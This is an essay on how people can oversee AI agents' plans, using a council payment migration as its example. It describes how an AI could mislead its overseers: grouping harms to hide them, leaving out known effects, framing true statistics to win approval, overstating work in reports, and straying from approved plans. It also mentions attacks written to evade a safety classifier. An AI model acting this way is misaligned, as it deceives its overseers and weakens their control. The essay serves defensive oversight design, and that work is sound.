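Even an accurate heading can change how important its contents seem. *Fault trees*, a 1978 psychology paper, studied diagrams that sort the possible failures of a system into branches. People thought a branch was more important when the researchers split it into two. If the effect also works in reverse, merging several flags will make them seem less important, and an AI could make a plan look better by merging its harms and splitting its benefits. The council should set the grouping rules before the AI writes its reports, and apply them to every plan.

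The same study found that people hardly noticed what the diagram left out. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that when a diagram omits some branches but includes one for "all other" causes, people give that branch too little of the missing probability. Overseers could similarly underestimate a group called "other minor effects", so every group needs a specific name, and a flag that fits no group should stand alone.

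### The finished report

The operators at Milford Haven had no screen with an overview of the process, and seven well-chosen items would not give the head of benefits an overview of the plan. The page should therefore begin with its total effects. These have to count each household once. If 600 households get a late payment, 900 have to confirm their address and 250 are in both groups, the number affected is

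$$600 + 900 - 250 = 1{,}250$$

The summary should also mention the 250, since they may have to deal with the council's paperwork while they wait for its money.

The top of the finished page reads:

> The plan is to move the payment records of 40,000 households to the new supplier, run both systems for two weeks, switch payments on 13 March, then close the old system. The decision is due by 19 February. In total, 1,250 households will get a late payment or have to confirm their address, and 250 of them will have to deal with both. Up to 2,000 households paid through a relative's account may have a payment rejected. The new supplier's staff will be able to read the bank details of all 40,000 households. After 12 April the council cannot return to the old records. Small costs add up to £9,000.

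The seven items follow:

| Priority | What will happen | Decision | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The old supplier deletes its copy of the records on 12 April. The last day to arrange an extension is 1 March. | Pay £2,000 to keep the copy for another 60 days, or accept the deletion | 10 |
| Medium | 600 households receive one payment up to three days late, compared with about 40 in a normal month. | Postpone the switch, pay these households from the old system for another month, or accept the delay | 4 |
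| Medium | The new supplier's support staff can read names, addresses and bank details. | Require the supplier to hide the bank details first, or accept the access | 4 |
| Medium | The new system may reject payments into relatives' accounts. The number is between zero and 2,000. | Approve a trial import of 500 records, or go ahead without one | 4 |
| Low (six flags) | Six services close for up to four hours each on 13 and 14 March. | Accept the weekend, or choose another | 2 |
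| Low (five flags) | Five letters have new wording or dates, and 900 households have to confirm their address. | Approve or change each letter | 2 |
| Low (five flags) | Five small costs come to £9,000, the largest of them £4,000 for overtime. | Approve or limit each cost | 2 |

On the screen, the separate flags appear directly under each low-priority heading. The group of letters, for instance, contains these five lines, each with its own choice:

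- 900 households have to confirm their address within 28 days.
- 3,000 households get a new reference number.
- 400 landlords get notice of a new payment date.
- 70 households that need large print get their next letter two days late.
- The yearly statement goes out a week later than usual.

The bottom of the page lists what the AI could not check, such as the bank details that the new supplier has not yet loaded. It also lists any untested safeguards, including the method for returning to the old system. The last line gives the number of additional consequences in the record (40) and links to them.

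The decisions on the page can affect one another. If the head of benefits moves the switch back by a week to avoid closing the website on 13 March, the deletion of the old records and the last day for an extension also move. The AI then has to work out the effects again and submit a new page, with the changes marked, before it copies the first record.

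## When the AI's report is wrong or incomplete

The page that reaches the head of benefits could be wrong even if it is well ranked and well grouped. The comparison with alarms is weakest here. At a refinery, an instrument measures the pressure, and a review team has decided in advance which readings set off an alarm. With a consequence report, the same AI draws up the plan, predicts its effects, chooses which effects to show and writes the wording. A gauge can stick, as one did at Buncefield, but it isn't more likely to stick when a correct reading would stop the delivery. If developers have trained an AI to get plans approved, its mistakes may well favour approval.

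### Four kinds of failure

The council's report could fail in four ways, shown here with invented examples:

| Failure | Example | Would better ranking or grouping help? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI did not foresee an effect | Each term, the school meals office takes children's ages from the old records. The plan doesn't copy the ages, because payments don't depend on them, so 3,000 children lose free meals in April. | No, because there is nothing to rank |
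| The AI foresaw an effect but got its size or probability wrong | The report forecasts 600 late payments, and 2,400 arrive late. | Only a little, because the ranking uses the same wrong number |
| The AI knew of an effect but left it out | A test with made-up records shows that the new system drops the notes on people whose addresses must stay secret. The report doesn't mention it. | No |
| The AI framed a true statement so that the overseer would approve | "98.5% of households will get their money on time." | Often, if the report has a fixed format |

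The 98.5% on-time figure is correct, since payments are late for 600 of 40,000 households. But it is so close to the normal 99.9% that a reader could miss the fifteenfold rise in late payments. Requiring every flag to give the number affected and the normal number would prevent this, but the report could still mislead through the choices it offers, such as "accept the delay or cancel the migration" when the council could also postpone. Yudkowsky's warning about explanations chosen for their effect on the listener applies here.

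The ranking gives overseers some protection when the AI gets a probability wrong, because it reserves a place for irreversible losses however unlikely the AI says they are. Effects missing from the report need a different remedy.

### How well agents foresee side effects

In large organisations, one change to a database can set off others that the person making it never sees. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, built a simulated company IT system with 55 such automatic processes and more than 4,000 smaller rules. In one case, an agent assigns a device to an employee who already has several. The system then lowers the employee's security clearance and, as a result, takes away other devices, but the agent sees only that the assignment succeeded.

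In one test, leading models from late 2025 had to predict which database entries would change after a given action, and all scored below 30%. The test was strict, and many errors were mix-ups between a person's name and the system's internal code for that person, which would hardly matter to an overseer. But the models also consistently listed too few changes.

Part of the problem was missing information. On a set of 50 longer tasks, agents finished between 2% and 8% without breaking a rule when they saw only the usual confirmation messages, and between 14% and 30% when they had a log of every change their actions had caused. A log of who uses the council's old records might have led the AI to the school meals office.

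Training on real outcomes helps too. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the recorded results of code changes, including failures in other programs that relied on the changed code. On real software libraries not seen in training, the model identified 49.9% of the affected components, compared with 27.6% before the training. It still missed about half of them, though larger models may do better.

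Agents also overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how likely an agent built on the same model was to solve each of 100 programming tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99% before the work began and 77% after it saw the finished work, but the agent solved only 22% of the tasks. The other two models were also overconfident, and the paper cites a 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues with a similar result. An AI this confident would underestimate the probability of every problem it flags.

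Newer models may forecast better than these. However, Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested seven models, some of them more recent, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), and several missed many more dangers when they had to look beyond the next action. A model that missed them could still score well on overall accuracy, because most actions are harmless. The council's report has to look weeks ahead, and some of its forecasts, such as the number of helpline calls, depend on how people behave, which none of these experiments tested.

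### How faithfully agents report

Most research on agents' reports concerns finished work, which should be easier to describe accurately than a plan because the agent can look up what happened.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents know about their work but don't report. Across 37 programming tasks, agents correctly answered 93.6% of detailed questions about their own work. A model that read only their reports could answer 52.0%, compared with 92.7% when it had the full record of the work. In one case, an agent had noticed that a password change might cause a server error on the user's other devices, but its reports never explained this.

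Even on questions that two models independently judged relevant to supervision, the gap was about 36 percentage points. Some gap is unavoidable, because no short report can answer every question. But when a model rewrote the reports at the same length, using the full record, readers recovered about eight points more. The choice of content therefore matters, although most of the gap remained.

More than half of the missing information concerned things the reports mentioned in too little detail to be useful. Since the agents answered well when asked, the council could attach a few standard questions to every plan, such as "What went wrong in your tests?" and "Who else uses these records?" This should recover much of the information left out by accident. It would work less well against an AI that had learned to hide problems, because the same AI would be answering the questions.

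False claims are common too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. Among 339 claims from cases in which an agent had backed down after a user challenged it, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. Often the agent had done real work but concluded more than the work showed. One agent cut a code checker's output down to the line with the number of files checked, 236, then reported "All clean." That line showed only that the check had run. Similarly, an AI could see that an import had finished and report that the records were correct.

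*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans, actions and final reports, using the same public collection of sessions as Yang and colleagues. On average, agents dropped 27.7% of the steps they had planned. The further they departed from the plan, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of what they had done. The measure is coarse, since a typical report contained only four claims, but it points to a danger for plan-level oversight. If the council's AI ran the two payment systems side by side for nine days instead of two weeks, its final report might still describe the two-week run that the head of benefits approved.

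### Why approvals can reward under-reporting

If developers train an AI on overseers' decisions, so that an approval raises its score and a rejection lowers it, they reward good plans but also reports that make poor plans look good. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. If reports that mention fewer problems win more approvals, training will strengthen whatever in the AI produced them.

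*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar problem in a language model that predicts what an agent will observe after an action. According to Yang and colleagues, the model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from AI judges without making the predictions more accurate.

A cap on flags adds to the pressure to underreport. If the AI loses points for exceeding 20 flags, it can drop the twenty-first, or search less thoroughly and never find it. A less thorough search is harder to detect, because it leaves no evidence that the AI knew of the effect. Even if excess flags only delay the plan, a plan with fewer flags gets approved faster. An AI rewarded for approvals could also learn to overload its reviewers deliberately.

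Rewarding an AI only for truthfulness does not prevent incomplete reports, since an empty report contains no false claims. Yang and colleagues suggest testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate, and one so cautious that it leaves out real progress. The accurate report should score highest. A test for consequence reports should also include a report that lists 500 effects so that nobody can accuse the AI of leaving something out.

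### A separate model that predicts consequences

The council could give the plan to a second AI, which would list the consequences without seeing the first AI's report. Software could then compare the two lists and show the head of benefits any serious effect that appears in only one. This could reveal omissions, wrong estimates and some misleading wording. The second AI's developers should reward it for accuracy and never for approvals.

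How much it helps depends on whether the two models miss the same things. If each misses 30% of serious effects independently, both miss only

$$0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$$

If the second model also misses 80% of what the first one misses, the figure is 24%, barely better than one model alone. Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest a large overlap. In 87% of tasks, their three models made the same forecast about whether the agents would succeed, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. When told to look for faults in the finished work, the models agreed on just 44% of tasks, but 38% of those agreements were right. The council should therefore ask the second AI what is wrong with the plan rather than whether the plan is sound.

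Zhao and colleagues tested predictors that advised agents directly. When software blocked each action until the predictor accepted it, all four agents broke fewer rules in digital office work. In simulated household tasks, only one agent completed more tasks safely. One agent's safety score was even higher when irrelevant text replaced the forecasts, but it completed less of its work. Some of the benefit may therefore come from obstructing the agent rather than from the forecasts. In another case, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as reassurance and went ahead without checking further.

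An overseer could make the same mistake with "the second AI found no problems", so it is better for the second AI to add missing effects and give no overall verdict. The second AI also can't find an effect that depends on information neither AI has. If no document mentions the school meals office, both will probably miss it.

### Comparing forecasts with what happened

A forecast can be checked against the outcome only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. Before the agent acts, the model in *EvoBelief* (2026) records the action's expected outcome, the visible change it should produce and any critical unknown. The council's forecast could read "600 late payments by 20 March, counted from the bank's rejection file".

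The AI that carried out the plan should not also count the results. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of them. For the council, the bank's file and the helpline's call records are better evidence than the AI's final report.

Software can do part of the comparison. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, comparing every change an agent made with the changes the user had authorised. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. Without those, the figure for successful runs was 4.1%. The same check on the council's plan would reveal an altered record that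 the plan didn't mention, but it would miss the lost school meals, because the AI would have done exactly what the head of benefits approved.

Over many plans, the comparison shows whether the AI's probabilities are realistic. If it gives 50 separate problems a 10% chance each, about five should happen. If 12 happen, the AI is almost certainly underestimating, since an accurate forecaster would see 12 or more only about once in 300 sets of 50. The errors are also useful for training, as in the experiment by Su and colleagues. *WMLLM* (2026) similarly makes an agent predict the consequences of its proposed solution and trains it partly on the error.

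Comparing forecasts with actual outcomes can't test forecasts for plans that the overseer rejected or changed. It also misses harm that nobody measures, such as a family that goes without food and never complains, and it comes too late to prevent irreversible harm.

### Penalties and deep audits

If someone later discovers that a report left out a serious effect, the developers can lower the AI's score in training, or the council can limit what the AI may do. For this to discourage omissions, the expected penalty has to exceed the expected gain. Let $V$ be the value of an approval to the AI, $r$ the amount by which showing the flag reduces the chance of approval, $q$ the chance that someone discovers the omission, and $F$ the penalty. Honest reporting pays if

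$$qF > rV$$

Suppose showing the flag makes approval 20 percentage points less likely. If the omitted effect is a 1 in 1,000 risk and people look for omissions only after something has gone wrong, the chance $q$ of catching the omission is at most 0.001. To deter the omission, the penalty would have to be more than 200 times the value of an approval. Later penalties are therefore weakest at deterring omissions about rare disasters, the harms that overseers most need to know about.

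If the AI loses points only for omitting effects it knew about, it can score better by not looking for them. It should lose points for omitting any serious effect that a reasonable search would have found, and someone has to decide what counts as a reasonable search.

Random deep audits make discovery less dependent on bad luck. An auditor takes a plan, goes through the AI's tests and working notes, asks other departments how they use the records, and writes an independent list of consequences. If the council audits 5% of plans and an auditor finds 80% of serious omissions, then

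$$q = 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.04$$

and the penalty needs to be only a little more than five times the value of an approval. As with seeded flags, software outside the AI's control should make the selection.

The council could audit large, irreversible plans more often than the rest. *CASEL* (2026) reports a simulation in which directing scrutiny by consequence and reversibility led to about half as many severe side effects as directing it by the agent's uncertainty. Every plan should still have some chance of an audit, or the AI could learn which plans are never audited.

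Software that checks reports for false claims is cheaper than an auditor but covers less. Yang and colleagues' detector found 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their test. It checks the claims a report makes, so it isn't designed to find effects the report omits. Yang and colleagues also warn that training an AI against an imperfect detector may teach the AI to evade it.

Audits leave most plans unexamined, and an auditor can miss what the AI missed. An auditor who called the school meals office would learn that it needs the children's ages, but might not think to call. The council's best protection against effects that nobody foresees is the ability to reverse them. The office will ask for its list when the summer term starts, after the old supplier is due to delete its copy of the data on 12 April. If the head of benefits has paid £2,000 to keep that copy for another 60 days, the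 council can still retrieve the ages and restore the meals.

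## How many plans people can oversee

So far the council has had one plan to approve. If its other departments also give work to AI agents, somebody will have to approve those plans too. The review times worked out earlier show how many plans one person could review.

### From minutes to plans per day

Suppose the council employs a full-time overseer, who spends 240 minutes a day judging flags and the rest of the day on questions, meetings and records. The finished report takes 28 minutes, so the overseer can judge eight such plans a day. If the flags aren't grouped, the report takes 38 minutes and the overseer can judge only six.

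Other work reduces the number further. Let $B$ be the daily review budget and $t$ the time for the report itself. If the report also contains $f$ false flags that take $a$ minutes each, and the AI submits $k$ revised reports that take $c$ minutes each, the number of plans per day is

$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{B}{t + f\,a + k\,c} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With invented figures for the extra work, the results are:

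| Review | Minutes per plan | Plans per day |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped report | 28 | 8 |
| Grouped report, plus five minutes to understand the plan | 33 | 7 |
| Grouped report with three false medium-priority flags | 40 | 6 |
| Grouped report, plus one revision that takes half as long | 42 | 5 |
| Grouped report with all three additions | 59 | 4 |

Even eight plans is a little optimistic. They take 224 minutes on average, and if review times vary as assumed earlier, the overseer has only about an 81% chance of finishing within 240 minutes. With seven plans, the overseer would almost certainly finish in time.

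Replanning during the work may be the easiest of these demands on an overseer's time to overlook. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. Some said that whenever they asked an agent to fix something, they had to review all the code again because the agent might have changed other parts. If the council's overseer had to reread the whole report after one revision, each plan would take 56 minutes and the number of plans they could oversee in a day would drop to four.

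Marking the changes should help if readers understand the marks. *Plover* (2026) describes a participant in a small early test of a planning tool who mistook a proposed new plan for additions to the current one. An overseer who made that mistake might think the old switch date still applied.

Agents also depart from plans without asking. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported. In 11.5% of the reports, the agent had strayed from the expected course, such as a plan its user had already seen. Only 1.8% concerned a bad plan. The true gap may be smaller, because users probably notice a departure more easily than a flaw in a plan they accepted. But these figures suggest that many problems start after approval, and the overseer needs time to deal with them.

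The calculation also assumes that the overseer can forget one plan before opening the next, but in practice several approved plans will be running at once. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, existing research doesn't establish how much one person can supervise in that situation.

### Whether plans are a better unit of approval than actions

Approving a plan takes less time than approving each of its steps. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median time for a conventional prompt was 16 seconds. At that rate, if the council's migration involved 300 commands, approving them one by one would take 80 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for approving the plan.

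People also reject plans far more often than permission prompts (39% versus 3%, according to Anthropic). But a user may reject a safe plan because they would have done the job differently.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a study of spreadsheet users, suggests that much of the 39% could be a matter of taste. Its 24 participants each did two tasks, one with an agent that started work immediately and one with an agent that first proposed a plan. The tasks were harmless, such as making a household budget or choosing a film, yet ten participants (42%) changed the first plan. Asking for a change isn't quite the same as rejecting a plan, but the similar rate shows that people can object often for reasons unrelated to danger.

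The finished spreadsheets were much the same with and without a plan. People took longer with a plan, 10.4 minutes on average compared with 8.8, but then made fewer corrections to the result. They also preferred the planning version on most measures. Fourteen liked being able to edit the plan, though only two edited it directly.

Participants stated an average of 4.1 requirements in answer to the agent's questions, but only 0.7 after seeing its plan. The council's AI should therefore ask the head of benefits questions such as "Which weeks are busiest for the helpline?" before it drafts anything. A few good questions could prevent a rejection and a second review.

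Plans that contain mistakes are a harder test. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks to do with an AI assistant, including paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The researchers had rated three of the assistant's plans as flawed. Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to give the right result. With one of these plans, the assistant still got the right result about three-quarters of the time. But another, which combined two currency exchanges into one step, never worked unless someone edited it.

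Letting people edit the plans helped only a little, with 10% to 13% of participants getting the currency exchanges right. On the three tasks where the plan was already perfect, editing lowered its average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, so its error rates are weak evidence about current agents, but people's willingness to trust a plausible plan is less likely to have changed.

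One task also shows why approving a plan can't replace checks during the work. The assistant's plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It produced the right result for 3% to 6% of participants when it carried out the plan automatically, and for 22% or 23% when people approved or corrected each step.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that several of the 17 developers they studied treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, and judged the result by it. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, so these habits may be less common elsewhere. If the head of benefits also judged the result by the plan, reviewing the plan carefully could even make the final check worse.

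A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review was good enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

These studies give good reasons to approve whole plans, because people can state their preferences before the work starts and the review is shorter. The studies don't show that people catch more dangers when they approve whole plans. To test this, researchers could put the same danger in a plan and in a permission prompt, as Anthropic did with a planted command, and count how many people stop each.

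### Christiano's objection

Eight plans a day is far fewer than a large organisation could use. Paul Christiano raised this problem on Arbital, in the discussion where Yudkowsky proposed that people check an AI's large effects. The argument has five steps:

1. In Yudkowsky's design, a person takes part in every medium- or long-term decision.
2. These decisions soon become too many for people. To make one of them well, a person may need advice from other AI systems, whose work requires more human decisions.
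3. An AI that can carry out instructions safely must already predict its user well, because it has to know what the user would call harm.
4. When such an AI predicts wrongly, the result is usually an ordinary mistake and not a catastrophe.
5. The AI should therefore usually predict the person's answer and act on it, and ask only sometimes.

The second step can make the demand grow very fast. Suppose each decision requires three other decisions, each of those requires three more, and this continues for four levels. One original decision then needs

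$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121$$

reviews. At 28 minutes each, they would keep the council's overseer busy for 14 days. An organisation could avoid some of this by covering the whole tree of decisions in one report, but that report would be longer and harder to judge.

In Christiano's solution, the AI asks the overseer about some plans and predicts the answer to the rest. If it asked about one plan in 20, an overseer who can judge eight plans a day could cover 160. Christiano argued that such an AI would fail catastrophically only if it made a wrong prediction, or if a version that always asked would have failed too.

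### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky mostly accepted that last claim. He disagreed about how well an AI can predict people and how much harm a wrong prediction can do.

Yudkowsky disputed the third step, arguing that a cautious AI might safely make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think of its long-term effects on society. If a "big" effect is a much simpler idea than a "bad" one, an AI might be safe enough to follow orders long before anyone could trust it to guess what those orders would be.

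Yudkowsky argued against the fourth step with the example of ten barrels that a person can see into and the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again. The guess is reasonable given what the AI knows, but obviously wrong to anyone who can look inside. Similarly, the head of benefits may have approved nine contracts with a supplier, then heard this morning that the supplier is about to go bankrupt. The AI has no way of knowing this, so it may predict a tenth approval.

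An AI can also miss a rare objection every time. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each round of decisions that a person would raise some important objection. The most likely answer in every round is "no objection", so an AI that always predicts the most likely answer would never predict one. Over 100 independent rounds, though, the chance that a real person would object at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

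Asking at random doesn't help much. If the AI consults the person in 5% of rounds, it has only about a 5% chance over the 100 rounds of asking in one where they would object. Yudkowsky added that people might answer differently if they hadn't seen the previous 99 questions because the AI had only imagined their answers.

Earlier in the discussion, Christiano had suggested the better rule of training the AI to recognise instructions that a person would have even a 1% chance of strongly opposing. An AI that asked about all of those would catch most rare objections, if its estimates were right. This deals with the arithmetic of the 100 rounds but not with the problem of the tenth barrel, because an AI that lacks the crucial fact will also misjudge the chance of an objection.

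Past approvals are also poor training data for these predictions. An AI that learned from Claude Code's permission prompts could be right 97% of the time by always predicting "yes", including for dangerous commands that people had approved without reading.

Christiano is right that people can't judge every plan if AI use grows much, and it is sensible for the AI to predict the council's answers on plans the council could reverse. Yudkowsky's reply seems stronger for plans that risk irreversible losses, because the council would discover a wrong prediction too late. The AI should ask the council about those plans, however sure it is of the answer.

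### Software that reviews first

The council could extend its capacity in several ways. Again with invented assumptions, and starting from eight plans a day, the gains might be:

| Change | Assumption | Plans per day |
|---|---|---|
| Software reviews plans first | It settles half of them without a person | 16 |
| Standing approval | 60% of plans belong to a class the council has already approved | 20 |
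| Another overseer | Both work at the same speed | 16 |
| A narrower agent | No plan has a high-priority flag, so each takes 18 minutes | 13 |

Software review has the most evidence, though the evidence is about actions rather than plans. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a program checks each action before it runs. If the program blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

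In Anthropic's study, the program alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), including 800 that people had approved. People stopped only six that the program missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, an improvement of less than one percentage point.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose the mode and may use each for different work. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote attacks designed to get past the program. The program missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

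The drawback of returning to manual approval is that it gives the decisions to the human reviewer, who did far worse in the test, just after the agent has attempted several actions that the program classified as dangerous. Someone has to step in, since the program may have blocked harmless actions, but one more ordinary prompt is unlikely to get their attention. The screen should show everything the program blocked and why, and the person should decide whether the whole plan still makes sense.

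Fewer interruptions let people run more agents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article Anthropic published about its customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. One engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once but returns to manual review when the agent comments on colleagues' code. Another checks every action on live infrastructure by hand. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

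Software could do much of the plan checking that needs no judgement. It could confirm that the forecast covers all 40,000 households and that the plan doesn't delete the only copy of the records. If a plan failed these checks, the software could return it to the AI before anyone read it. Overseers would still have to decide whether 600 households should wait three days for their money.

### Standing approval

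The council could also approve a class of plans in advance, such as letter rewordings that don't affect any deadline or legal right. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a similar idea on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day with 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

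One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, software allowed eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the person. The third group wrote four rules beforehand, one each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Method | Excess actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
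| A person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Software reviews first | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Rules written in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The people who wrote rules put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most excess actions therefore came back to them as prompts, and they approved 67% of those. People who saw every action approved only 40% of the same actions. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment doesn't establish why they approved more. Including the time to write the rules, this method was not reliably faster than reviewing every action.

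Some of the excess actions were mild. All 31 rule-writers who received a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call, and many people would welcome one. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later than the other groups, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that rules save work, since an "ask" rule saves none.

In the group with software review, the software correctly sent all seven excess actions to a person, but people approved 46% of them. Claude Code's program did better partly because it could block an action itself. If an action should never happen, software should block it rather than send it to a person for approval.

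A council committee would probably write firmer rules than people in an 11-minute experiment. It could require evidence before approving a class of plans. If overseers have reviewed 300 plans of one kind and none caused a serious problem, the council can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such plans will cause one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without treating success in one class as evidence about another, so 300 safe changes to letters should not count as evidence that moving bank details is safe.

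### More overseers, or slower and narrower agents

If the council had 100 plans a day to review, it would need 13 overseers at eight plans each. None of them would see every plan, so the council would depend even more on regular checks for effects that add up across plans.

Slowing the agents down doesn't let people review more, but it keeps demand within what they can handle. The benefit is larger than it looks, because queues grow long when reviewers are almost fully busy. If plans arrive at random during review hours and the overseer takes them in order, the average wait before a review starts is

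$$W = \frac{\lambda\,(t^2 + s^2)}{2\,(1 - \lambda t)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of plans arriving per minute of review time, $t$ is the average review time and $s$ is its standard deviation, which is about 6.3 minutes for the grouped report. With eight plans a day, a plan waits an average of 206 minutes of review time, or most of a day. With six, it waits 34 minutes. Since reviewing a quarter fewer plans shortens the wait by more than four-fifths, the council should plan for about six a day per overseer and keep the rest of the time for revisions and surprises.

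Agents with narrower permissions need less review because they can do less damage. If an agent can copy records but has no permission to delete them, its plans will never need a flag about deletion. The council then needs a person to close the old system, which seems a minor inconvenience for a job that happens once in several years.

### Human attention as a limited resource

Several works from 2026 treat the overseer's attention as something an organisation can run out of. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists it with computing power, money and time as a resource to allocate, and notes that reviewers were scarce even before agents began to produce code. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a failure.

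Overseers can also lose their skills, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The more an automatic system does, the less practice its overseer gets, and the less prepared they are when it fails. The paper recommends that developers give overseers' needs the same importance as agents' abilities, and that employers rotate the work, keep their staff's skills up and train people to recognise fatigue.

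Having software review plans first creates a serious difficulty, because if it settles every routine plan, the overseer sees only the unusual ones and may forget what a normal plan looks like. The council could have its overseer review one routine plan a day from scratch. If the overseer can review eight plans a day, this would take an eighth of that capacity, but it would also show whether the software's decisions were right.

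*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how heavy their mental load is and whether the system recovers. By these measures, an overseer who approves six plans a day and catches most serious problems is doing better than one who approves 30 and catches few, so people can't tell from the number of approvals whether oversight is working.

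### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises the Act as requiring overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and intervene in, override or reverse its actions. They must also stay alert to the tendency to trust automation too much.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European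 Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

The standalone category includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. In an EU country, a council's AI would count as high-risk if it decided who is entitled to benefits, but might not if it only moved payment records. Some duties already apply. For example, organisations that use AI must take measures to help their staff understand it.

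Lawyers disagree about how much the delay matters. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat it as a general pause. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly give the EU more time. That time can be used to finish the technical standards, which will describe how developers can comply.

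Article 14 sets no limit on the number of plans per overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* criticises rules of this kind for listing what overseers must do without addressing whether they can realistically do it. An organisation can check this with the calculation above. If one person had to approve 100 plans in 240 minutes, each plan would get 2.4 minutes, less than the time assumed here for a single medium-priority flag. It would be hard to argue that this person could interpret the system's output, let alone notice an anomaly.
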